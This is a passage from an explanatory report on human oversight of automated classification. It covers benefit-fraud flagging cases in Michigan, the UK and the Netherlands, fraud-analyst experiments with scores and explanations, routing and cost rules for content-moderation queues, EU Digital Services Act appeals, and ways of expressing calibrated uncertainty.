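| Further review, progress by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Full review of people who had not appealed, August 2017 | over 62,000 | about 44,000 (70%) |

The groups may overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The often-quoted 93% applies to the first group, which was drawn from the 53,633 cases the system flagged between October 2013 and August 2015. 70% is the safer figure for the whole affair.

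A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. In the May 2017 group, 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of these claimants may have hidden their wages, but the agency had penalised them on evidence that couldn't distinguish them from the man in the example.

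Michigan stopped the automatic rulings in August 2015 and left those decisions to trained staff. In 2017 it agreed to wider reforms and began refunding $20.8 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn.

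### Flights out and no flights back

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a related mistake in 2025 using a simple data match. Parents can lose Child Benefit if they move abroad, so HMRC compared its claims with Home Office travel records. In a 2024 pilot, staff first checked payroll data to see whether a parent was still earning wages in the UK. *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that HMRC couldn't get the experienced staff it had planned to use for the first full rollout. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead and moved the check to the end of the enquiry.

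More than 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, published before the audit was complete, put the number above 17,000. Some families had booked flights but never taken them. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic of Ireland, so the Home Office had recorded only the outward journey.

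The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC confirmed the claimant was ineligible in 38% of the matches it investigated, down from 54% in the pilot. Even at 38%, a match is a good reason for staff to phone the claimant, and the rollout saved £60 million. But neither rate is nearly high enough to justify stopping a family's payments before checking with them.

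HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check back at the start. Claimants now get a month to prove they are eligible before payments stop, and can send evidence online. The travel data hasn't become much better evidence of emigration, but HMRC now treats a match as a reason to ask the claimant.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A human reviewer would have prevented many of Michigan's mistakes, but only if she had known what to check. The Dutch tax authority did have reviewers. From 2013, it used a model trained on earlier cases to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and it sent the highest-scoring applications to officials for a manual check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

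One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An official who didn't know this couldn't object to it, and might well have assumed that the computer had found something in the application itself. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The model was only part of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole benefit for the year. A reviewer could find a real but trivial error, confirm the flag and set off a demand for tens of thousands of euros. Giving reviewers better reasons for the score would have helped with the discrimination, but the harsh penalties needed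 a different remedy.

In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam's welfare department knew this history when it built Smart Check, a model for screening applications for social assistance. The model used 15 pieces of data about an application, and an employee checked whatever it flagged. In the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam described the model's target as applications that needed further investigation, a far more modest label than "fraud". The city also tested the model for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics.

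Those tests found bias, and the city revised the model before trying it on real applications. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often, while the pilot version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city judged the system neither fair nor effective enough and dropped it.

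Amsterdam's pilot shows that careful wording can't fix a poor selection. An employee who reads "needs investigation" and investigates with an open mind will clear an honest applicant, but that applicant still goes through an investigation that others avoid. One possible explanation for the poor selection is that Smart Check learned from past applications, and a record of which ones needed investigation partly reflects whom caseworkers chose to investigate. The pilot still served its purpose, because the city measured the results on real people and stopped before scaling the system up.

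### How fair is a flag in the UK today?

DWP still uses its model for advances on Universal Credit. The table uses the model's fairness assessment for 2024/25 to compare how often the model rated each group's requests high-risk, and how often staff then refused payment, which DWP counts as confirming the flag. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Rated high-risk | Flags confirmed |
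|---|---|---:|---:|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Claimants in couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Claimants reporting an illness | Claimants reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP calls a result good when both numbers are on the same side of 1. By that test, the figures for couples are good and those for nationality need attention. But for a reviewer, a flag on someone in a couple deserves extra doubt, as does one on an older claimant, because staff confirmed flags on people in couples only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants. Staff confirmed flags on non-UK nationals about as often as flags on UK nationals. The problem for non-UK nationals is the number of checks, since honest claimants in this group were more than twice as likely to face one.

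If employees were quicker to refuse foreign claimants, the 0.97 figure would not show it. DWP also warns that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request in the "non-UK" group may not come from a foreign national.

IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined confidential information about the model and was satisfied that it doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That is compatible with the 2.27 figure, since a model can treat groups differently through other characteristics that are more common in one of them. Removing nationality from the inputs, as critics of the Dutch model wanted, may therefore leave much of the difference in place.

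DWP concluded that discrimination was a minimal concern, but promised to retrain the model because of the results for age and nationality. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test. Too few high-risk claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to analyse the results by race or sex. The minister's October 2026 reply about AI referrals, published by UK Parliament, included no rates by protected characteristic, although the MP had asked for them.

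### Do scores and reasons help fraud analysts?

The Dutch officials saw no reasons, and DWP's staff see neither a reason nor a score. Two experiments tested whether professional fraud analysts do better with this information, and both used real orders from the same online retailer.

In the first, described in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts reviewed orders that were hard for the model to classify. They saw the order data alone at first, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Three common techniques (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) produced these lists.

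Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and more orders. Half the orders in the first study were fraudulent, while the second kept the real rate of 15%. The second study also let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers counted those orders as correctly decided but added ten minutes for each.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
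|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 |

The score made analysts faster in both studies, but it lowered their accuracy to roughly chance in the first and raised it in the second. The second result deserves more weight because its mix of orders was realistic. Half the orders in the first study were fraudulent, and analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest orders may do badly with that mix.

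Even so, accuracy is a strange measure here. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the second study. That's why the researchers also measured the money lost through wrong decisions, and by that measure the score made no significant difference. The score mainly helped honest customers. The share of them that analysts wrongly rejected fell from 18.7% to 12%, while the share of fraud caught stayed about the same. For a benefits agency, fewer wrongful refusals would be a considerable gain.

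Much of the time saved came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues, which fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders. At ten minutes per referral, that accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. The drop is good if the analysts no longer needed help, but worrying if the score only made them feel more certain.

The explanations did make the analysts feel surer. They were certain of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score and between 27% and 36% with an explanation. But the explanations didn't significantly improve their decisions compared with the score alone in either study, and in the second study they also slowed the analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues then tried fake explanations, some made of random features and some of useless ones such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. The analysts rated these as poor information, but their decisions were about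 as good as with the real explanations.

A list of influential features is a weak reason for flagging an order. "Time since last transaction" highlighted in red shows what moved the score, but an analyst still has to work out whether there is an innocent explanation. The analysts asked for reasons they could check against the rest of the order, and for a record of how accurate similar explanations had been.

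Three analysts at one retailer are a small basis for general conclusions. They also saw the data-only cases first, so practice may partly explain why they worked faster later. The orders came from the band where the model was least certain, so its score and reasons were least useful there. Current language models can write explanations that cite the evidence and mention what might clear the customer, but neither study tested such explanations.

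### Would explanations help fraudsters?

Agencies often object that fraudsters will use any explanation to avoid detection next time. Trendall reports that DWP left details out of 17 fields of its public record on the advances model for roughly this reason. The objection has some force, because a fraudster who learned that a certain answer on the form raises the score could easily change it in his next application.

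That is a good reason not to publish the model's weights and thresholds, but a poor reason not to tell the reviewer what raised the score. A caseworker can already see a claimant's address and bank details. If she learns that the score rose because the bank account appears on three other claims, the added risk is that she might leak it, and agencies already have to manage that risk for everything else in the file. DWP says it hides the rating from its staff to prevent bias, which is a separate and stronger argument.

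The person under suspicion needs less information than the reviewer. She needs to know which fact is in dispute, but rarely how much it added to a score. Michigan could have written, "Your employer reported $6,500 for this quarter. Which weeks did you work?" An honest claimant could answer in a minute, while a dishonest one would learn only that the agency has his employer's wage records, which he probably knew and can't change. Facts from independent records are generally safer to disclose than facts claimants report themselves, because they are harder for claimants to fake.

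Organised gangs and criminal investigations are harder cases. A gang can send in many applications and learn from which ones get through, even if nobody explains the refusals. In a criminal investigation, an early warning may give a suspect time to move money, and UK law makes it an offence for bank staff to tip off a customer about a money-laundering report when this could harm an investigation. Here it makes sense to show the reviewer everything now and tell the suspect later. But an agency that wants to impose a penalty must eventually disclose its case so that the person can answer it.

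Outside inspectors can examine information that should be kept from the public and the suspect. The IMA examined DWP's confidential information, although everyone else has to take its conclusion on trust. Amsterdam went further and gave journalists several versions of Smart Check, along with data on how it had rated real applicants. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that someone still has to check decisions to keep information secret. People can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law, but they have no equivalent way to challenge what a department leaves out of its algorithm record.

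## Which classifications should reach a human moderator, and in what order?

Social media platforms classify far more items than any benefits agency does, and their moderators can review only a small share of them. The rule for choosing which items to review therefore determines which mistakes moderators have a chance to correct.

### The queue

When a user publishes a post, a model estimates the probability that it breaks the platform's rules. The platform automatically removes the post if the estimate is above an upper threshold and leaves it up if the estimate is below a lower one. Posts in between join a queue for a moderator, who keeps or removes each one. The online retailer in the fraud experiments sorted its orders in much the same way. Other users can also add posts to the queue by reporting them.

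Review order matters because a post stays either visible or hidden while it waits. A threat left visible for six hours may already have done harm, and a hidden announcement of tonight's demonstration is useless if a moderator restores it tomorrow.

Platforms can order the queue by severity (how much harm a post could do), by reach (how many people will see it), by score, or by uncertainty (how close the score is to 50%). In this invented queue, each ordering puts a different post first.

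| Post | Probability of violation | Expected views | Comes first by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Possible death threat to a neighbour | 0.30 | 40 | Severity |
| Video with a possibly dangerous health tip | 0.10 | 900,000 | Reach |
| Crude insult | 0.97 | 300 | Score |
| Sarcastic remark about a minister | 0.50 | 2,000 | Uncertainty |

Ordering by severity guards against the worst outcomes, but moderators may spend much of the day reviewing joking death threats. Ordering by reach limits the number of people exposed but neglects harassment, which can do harm even when only its target sees it. Reach should also include expected future views, since removing a video that everyone has already watched achieves little. Ordering by score gives moderators the posts most likely to break the rules, which the model would mostly have classified correctly anyway. This suits a platform that lets only humans remove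 posts. Ordering by uncertainty gives moderators the posts on which the model does little better than chance, though some mistakes, such as misreading a sarcastic remark, may hardly matter.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can combine all four considerations. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Suppose the penalty is 10 for wrongly removing a post, 5 for wrongly leaving one up, and 1 for a review.

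Automatic removal is a mistake only if the post was innocent, so its average cost is 10(1 − *p*). Automatic approval is a mistake only if the post was a violation, so its average cost is 5*p*. A moderator who is always right avoids both mistakes for a cost of 1. A review is therefore worthwhile when even the cheaper automatic choice costs more than the review:

min((1 − *p*) × cost of wrongful removal, *p* × cost of wrongful approval) > cost of review.

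With these numbers, removing a post is worse than reviewing it when *p* is below 0.9, and approving it is worse than reviewing it when *p* is above 0.2. Posts between 0.2 and 0.9 therefore go to a human.

A review saves the most at *p* = 2/3, where removal and approval both have an expected cost of 3.33. This probability is above one half because wrongful removal costs more than wrongful approval here, so the platform needs more evidence to remove a post than to approve it. If a review cost more than 3.33, no post would be worth reviewing.

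When moderators can't review every post in the range, they should start with those where even the less harmful automatic choice has the highest expected harm. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) recommends the same ranking. The harm assigned to each mistake reflects its severity and reach. Suppose that wrongly leaving up the death threat is given a harm of 100 rather than 5, and wrongly leaving up the health video a harm of 200 because so many people would see it. The video then comes first, with an expected harm of 9, followed by the threat at 7 and the sarcastic remark at 2.5. The insult scores only 0.3, so the platform removes it without a review.

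If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the rule is simply to review the posts closest to *p* = 0.5. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from this case and search for the best pair of thresholds under a fixed limit on the number of reviews. They simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases caught and has a maximum of 1. With a fifth of cases going to review, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93, and each further review raised F1 by less.

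Muric and Minton also ran the procedure on a real system for matching duplicate records, where they calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases under review. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had no correct answers for these records. They calculated F1 from the system's own scores, assuming the scores were well calibrated, so an overconfident system would have produced the same figure.

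### If the moderator is sometimes wrong

Both the routing rule and Muric and Minton's framework assume that the moderator is always right. Suppose instead that the moderator misjudges a share *e* of posts, and that this share is the same for posts that break the rules and posts that don't. The expected loss from a review is then 1 + *e*(10(1 − *p*) + 5*p*), where the second term comes from the moderator's mistakes. As *e* rises, the range of posts worth reviewing shrinks quickly.

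| Moderator's error rate | Posts worth reviewing |
|---:|---|
| 0% | *p* from 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 10% | *p* from 0.36 to 0.84 |
| 20% | *p* from 0.50 to 0.78 |
| 35% or more | None |

Even this table is optimistic, because it uses the same moderator error rate for every post. Moderators probably do worst on borderline posts, which are the ones the rule sends them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelling posts for a benchmark agreed on every post in the "safe" group but disagreed on 163 moderated posts and 120 near-moderated ones. Most of these disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats, for which the social network Bluesky relies on human moderators.

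Working moderators disagree as well. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. Moderators disputed one case in seven, often because the user's intention was unclear, as with suspected trolling. Almost half of the disputed cases involved automated decisions. A dispute doesn't show which side was wrong, and for some posts the written rules may not give a single right answer. For those posts, the platform needs a clearer rule or a second opinion from someone with the authority to interpret the existing ones.

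### Does sending uncertain comments to moderators work?

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of choosing which comments to send to moderators first. One prioritized the comments with the highest toxicity scores, a common practice at the time. The other prioritized those with the most uncertain scores, ranked by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the toxicity score *p* is 0.5. The researchers trained several versions of BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from news sites, of which only around 2.5% were toxic. A simulated moderator who was always right reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

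Their measure of review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. It has a simple relation to the accuracy of the model and moderator together:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency.

If a model classifies 92% of comments correctly, and moderators review 5% of all comments and correct the model's errors in 40% of those, combined accuracy rises to 94%. The other 60% of the reviews change nothing.

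Accuracy is a poor guide when toxic comments are rare, just as it is when fraud is rare, so Kivlichan and colleagues preferred AUROC, the chance that a random toxic comment ranks above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They calculated it after the moderator's corrections.

Ordering by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points and the combined AUROC by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the ordering improved the combined AUROC more than any change to the model did. The advantage was clearest when moderators could review only a small share of the comments. When they could review more, ordering by toxicity sometimes did better on other measures, including combined accuracy on Wikipedia once moderators reviewed more than a tenth of the comments. This is probably because the models made more false alarms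 than misses, so a moderator who reviews enough high-scoring comments will find many that the model wrongly flagged.

Yadav's newer study complicates the result. It tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from the same news-site collection, and treated the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that the comment was a violation. It assigned a penalty of 5 to wrongly leaving a comment up, 1 to wrongly removing one, and 0.5 to each review. These penalties put the cutoff between automatic approval and removal at about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

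Sending moderators the comments with raw scores closest to 0.5 worked well, but by accident. The model overestimated toxicity, so a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a probability of about 0.24, which was fairly near the cutoff. After Yadav corrected the scores, sending comments near 0.5 did slightly worse than picking them at random, while ranking by the expected loss from the automatic choice kept the earlier advantage. Improving a model's probabilities can therefore make the review queue worse unless the platform also changes the rule for selecting comments.

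### Uncertain posts and disputed posts

A platform may also want humans to decide on posts that people disagree about, such as satire or a slur that a minority uses about itself. A model's confidence can be a bad way to find them. Yadav tested whether low confidence picked out the quarter of comments that divided raters most, and it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.46). One sarcastic comment about 49 murder victims got a toxicity score of 0.96, though only 30% of raters called it toxic.

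Yadav got a better signal by asking the same model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. Comments with several borderline answers were often disputed, and the score rose to 0.75. But it fell back to 0.52 on a separate collection of hate speech, perhaps because the six questions didn't match what people disagreed about there.

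Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success with 1,000 items from that second collection. They gave one model five sets of instructions, such as focusing on preventing harm or on protecting free expression, and compared the verdicts and reasons. They were most interested in posts for which the five versions gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, because more information about the post would probably not settle these cases. The pattern of verdicts and reasons predicted human disagreement with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone and 0.61 for a single version's stated confidence. The gain is useful for five model calls per post, but the method is still far from reliable at detecting disagreement.

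These methods serve a different purpose from the routing rule. Under Yadav's costs, automatically removing a comment that splits raters evenly costs about as much as reviewing it, so sending it to a moderator saves no money. A platform that wants a human to make the value judgment has to reserve some review time for such comments.

### Learning when to leave a post to a human

With learned deferral, the system also estimates how likely the moderator is to be right, which routing by uncertainty ignores. Suppose a model is 80% sure about a post in Tagalog. If the moderator on duty reads Tagalog and gets 95% of such posts right, the system should hand the post over. If the moderator relies on a poor translation and gets 60% right, the system should keep the post or find another moderator.

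Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model to defer to a human. If all mistakes are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Each training example includes the correct label and the human's decision. Training always rewards the correct label, and it also rewards "defer" on examples that the human got right. The model can then specialize in the kinds of post that the human often gets wrong.

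Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, using a simulated expert who was less reliable on tweets in African American English. The combined system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with about 89.5% for a model alone. A simpler method, which estimates the model's and the expert's reliability separately and picks whichever seems more reliable, reached 92.4%. The advantage of learning both together was larger when training data was scarce. In a test on photographs with 2,000 training examples, learning both together reached 70%, compared with 62% for the simpler method.

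In the same experiment, the model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. A simulated expert who was equally reliable on both groups had a gap of only 3 points. Yet when the simpler method divided the tweets between the model and the expert, the gap grew to 44.9 points. The learned method's gap was not significantly smaller. A platform therefore has to measure the errors of the model and moderators working together, because testing them separately can miss this problem.

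Another practical obstacle is that the system can't learn where moderators are weak without correct labels from another source. If the platform treats each moderator's decision as the right answer, moderators will appear never to make mistakes, and the system will learn to defer to them too much. Moderators also change jobs, get tired and work in different languages. More recent work, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), deals with experts who vary.

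### Confident errors and random checks

Every method that relies on the model's score misses the model's confident mistakes. If the model gives a harmless post a score of 0.97, the platform removes it and no moderator sees it. Kivlichan and colleagues say this is likely to happen to reclaimed slurs and to replies that quote abuse to criticise it, because models tend to react to particular words or dialects.

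Such errors can be common. When Yadav's model gave scores of about 0.97, only 49% of raters on average called the comments toxic. Under the earlier costs of 10, 5 and 1, automatic removal has an expected cost of 0.3 if the true probability is 0.97, so a review isn't worthwhile. If the true probability is 0.49, the expected cost is 5.1 and the post should go to a moderator, but the rule removes it automatically because it relies on the model's score. The moderators' later decisions won't correct the model, since they cover only the posts that reached the queue.

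The remedy is to send moderators a random sample of the posts that the system removed or approved automatically. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts a day, and moderators check 300 of them and find 12 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 7%, so the platform is probably wrongly removing several thousand posts a day. The sampled posts should look like any others in the queue, as DWP's control cases do, so that moderators don't simply confirm a removal that has already happened.

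Checking the approved posts takes a larger sample, because violations among them are rare. If one in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 300 will contain no violations about three times out of four. A platform can sample more heavily from widely seen posts, where a miss does more harm, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall violation rate.

The platform should also break down the results by language and type of post. At a 4% error rate, automatic removal costs 0.4 per post, which is still less than the cost of reviewing each one. But that average could include a 20% error rate in one dialect. Automatic removal would cost 2 per post in that dialect, so the platform should send all those posts to a moderator.

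The 4% is uncomfortable even if no group does worse. Under the rule, the platform keeps wrongly removing thousands of posts a day because finding them would cost too much. The people who wrote them already know something is wrong, so giving them an easy way to complain can find many of the errors the queue misses.

### What EU law gives the person whose post came down

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, creates such a route. Under the text that the Council of the European Union published for adoption in 2022, a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the legal ground or rule the service applied, and the ways to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether automated tools found the post or helped make the decision.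 Bulk commercial spam is exempt. Online platforms must also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

Users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not fully automate them. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, usually at little or no cost, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Very small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

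So the Act lets a platform remove a post automatically and involve a human only if someone complains. That is much weaker than the ICO's test for meaningful involvement, which requires a person to step in before a decision takes effect. It is more realistic for millions of posts, but it leaves out everyone who doesn't complain. The statement has to mention automation but not the score, so a user can't tell whether the removal was a close call.

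The Act also requires platforms to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", independent organisations that national authorities have recognised for their expertise in illegal content. This can bring serious posts to a moderator sooner, including posts that the model scored as harmless. A report from an ordinary user may wait longer as a result.

Platforms also have to publish yearly reports with the number of complaints, the number of decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Reversals alone don't measure the error rate. If a platform removes 100,000 posts, receives 2,000 complaints and restores 600 posts, it has reversed 30% of the contested decisions but only 0.6% of all removals. The 30% figure probably overstates the error rate, as with Michigan's appeals, and the 0.6% figure probably understates it, because many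 people with good cases never complain. To get a better estimate, the platform would have to check a random sample of the 98,000 removals that nobody contested.

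## How should the system express its uncertainty?

A platform uses scores mainly to choose which posts a moderator sees. Once she is reviewing a post, the score is also meant to show her how far to trust the label. Many systems give her only a number such as 0.9 or a word such as "high". Whether this helps her depends on what the score measures and whether anyone has checked it.

### What a score of 0.9 should mean

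In a hypothetical test, a system's score is the stated chance that its label is right. The system is calibrated if it is right as often as its scores indicate. To check this, someone gathers past cases with similar scores, finds the correct label for each and counts how many the system got right.

| Score | Cases | Right, calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
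| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The overconfident system is off by 10 points at one score and 20 at the other. Its expected calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by the number of cases, is 0.15.

An average can hide large errors. Suppose the calibrated system classed 100 buildings as military, each with 0.9 confidence, and an auditor splits the buildings by their history.

| Buildings scored 0.9 | Number | Correctly classed | Share right |
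|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same use since construction | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Converted from another use | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The system passes the overall test, yet 40% of its labels on converted buildings are wrong. The school in Minab, once part of a naval base, would fall into this category. A system can also pass overall but be poorly calibrated for a particular group of people. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely test calibration even for the whole population, let alone within each group.

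A calibrated score can also be useless. In the worked example of benefit fraud, where one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that gave every claim a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone find a fraud. Scores also have to differ between right and wrong labels. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

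Even when scores are well calibrated, so that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are right, they can't show the reviewer which 30% are wrong. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) describes this problem. To find the errors, the reviewer needs to know why the system is uncertain.

### Four doubts in one number

Suppose a benefits agency's software finds a claimant and a man on the same tenancy agreement. It classes her as living with a partner, which would cut her payments, and gives the label a score of 0.95. At least four things could be wrong.

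| Source of doubt | In this case | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the class | They may be housemates | Questions about the household |
| Reliability of the evidence | The record may belong to someone with the same name | A date of birth |
| Age of the evidence | The agreement is four years old | A current agreement |
| Clarity of the class | He stays three nights a week, and the rules don't say whether that counts | A ruling from whoever sets the rules |

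The 0.95 may cover only the question of fit. If the developers tested the software on new tenancy agreements and found that 95% of such pairs were couples, the score is accurate for a new agreement. But suppose 10% of these couples stop living together each year. After four years, only about 66% are still together (0.9⁴), and the chance that this claimant lives with the man as a couple is about 62% (0.95 × 0.66). The screen still shows 0.95 because the model doesn't use the age of the record as an input.

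The reviewer needs the record's date as well as the score. The developers could add the record's age as an input and recalibrate, so that the screen showed 0.62. That would be a better number, but it would look the same as a 0.62 based on a new agreement between two people who might be housemates. A single phone call could show that the man in the old record left years ago, while a call confirming the possible housemates' address would change nothing.

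Doubt is hardest to express as a probability when the category itself is unclear. If the rules don't settle whether someone who stays three nights a week is a partner, no fact can make the score right or wrong. A model that learned from past decisions can at best predict what officials usually decide. Showing that prediction as a 60% chance that someone "has a partner" would make a gap in the rules look like missing evidence.

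### How US intelligence analysts word their doubts

Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on how to express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, sets their current rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive specifies seven terms for how likely something is.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---:|
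| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts' confidence in the basis for a judgment is separate from how likely they think an event is. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analysts' grasp of the topic. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They should also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as the age of the information or gaps in it, and where appropriate name any development that would change their assessment.

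Separating probability from confidence has caused problems in practice. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, reports that agencies disagreed about what confidence levels meant, that senior readers found them confusing, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also points out that the two measures can't be fully independent. It makes no sense to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then that confidence in this judgment is low, because weak evidence should already have lowered the probability, just as the old tenancy agreement should lower the 0.95.

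According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with using percentages to express uncertainty in two of its main product lines. The National Intelligence University reports that the agency also used letters to show its confidence in the source material before dropping the pilot.

The directive's duty to explain the cause of the doubt seems worth copying. A reviewer who sees only "low confidence" on a benefits flag would have to guess at the reason, but if the system writes "The tenancy agreement is four years old", she can tell what to do next.

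### Percentages, frequencies and words

The format can change the impression a flag gives, even if the underlying estimate is the same. Here are three ways to express the chance that a flag from the benefit fraud example is right.

| Format | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "8% chance of fraud" |
| Natural frequency | "About 8 of 100 claims flagged like this one are fraudulent" |
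| Directive 203 scale | "Fraud is very unlikely" |

A percentage is short, and a reviewer can compare it with a cutoff. The online retailer in the fraud experiments, for example, would save money by blocking orders with more than a 21% chance of fraud. But an unexplained percentage is easy to misread, because "90%" might be the share of fraud that the model catches, the share of its flags that are right, or an uncalibrated score.

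A natural frequency avoids this by naming the group it counts. It also shows the reviewer that the other 92 claimants were honest. The agency can use one only if staff have checked enough similar flags. If they have checked 25 and found two frauds, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 26%. The screen should therefore show "2 of 25" rather than "8 of 100".

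Many agencies would call this claim "high risk", while an intelligence analyst using the verbal scale would have to call fraud "very unlikely". Both labels are defensible, because fraud is far more common among flagged claims than among all claims but still improbable in each flagged claim. Fixed terms prevent two officials from meaning different things by "likely", but their probability ranges are too wide for some decisions. An order that is "unlikely" to be fraudulent, at 20–45%, could fall on either side of the retailer's cutoff.

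### A list of possible classes

When there are several classes, a system can also show every class that remains plausible. A reviewer who reads only "barracks, 55%" doesn't know whether the other 45% is "warehouse" or "school", and the difference matters a great deal.

Conformal prediction is a method for building lists of possible classes with an error rate chosen in advance. For example, an organisation might accept that the list will omit the true class in 10% of cases.

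1. Staff run the model on 99 past cases whose true class they know and which the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, they take the probability the model gave to the true class and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the truth was a surprise to the model.
3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, the system lists every class with a result of 0.85 or less, which means every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

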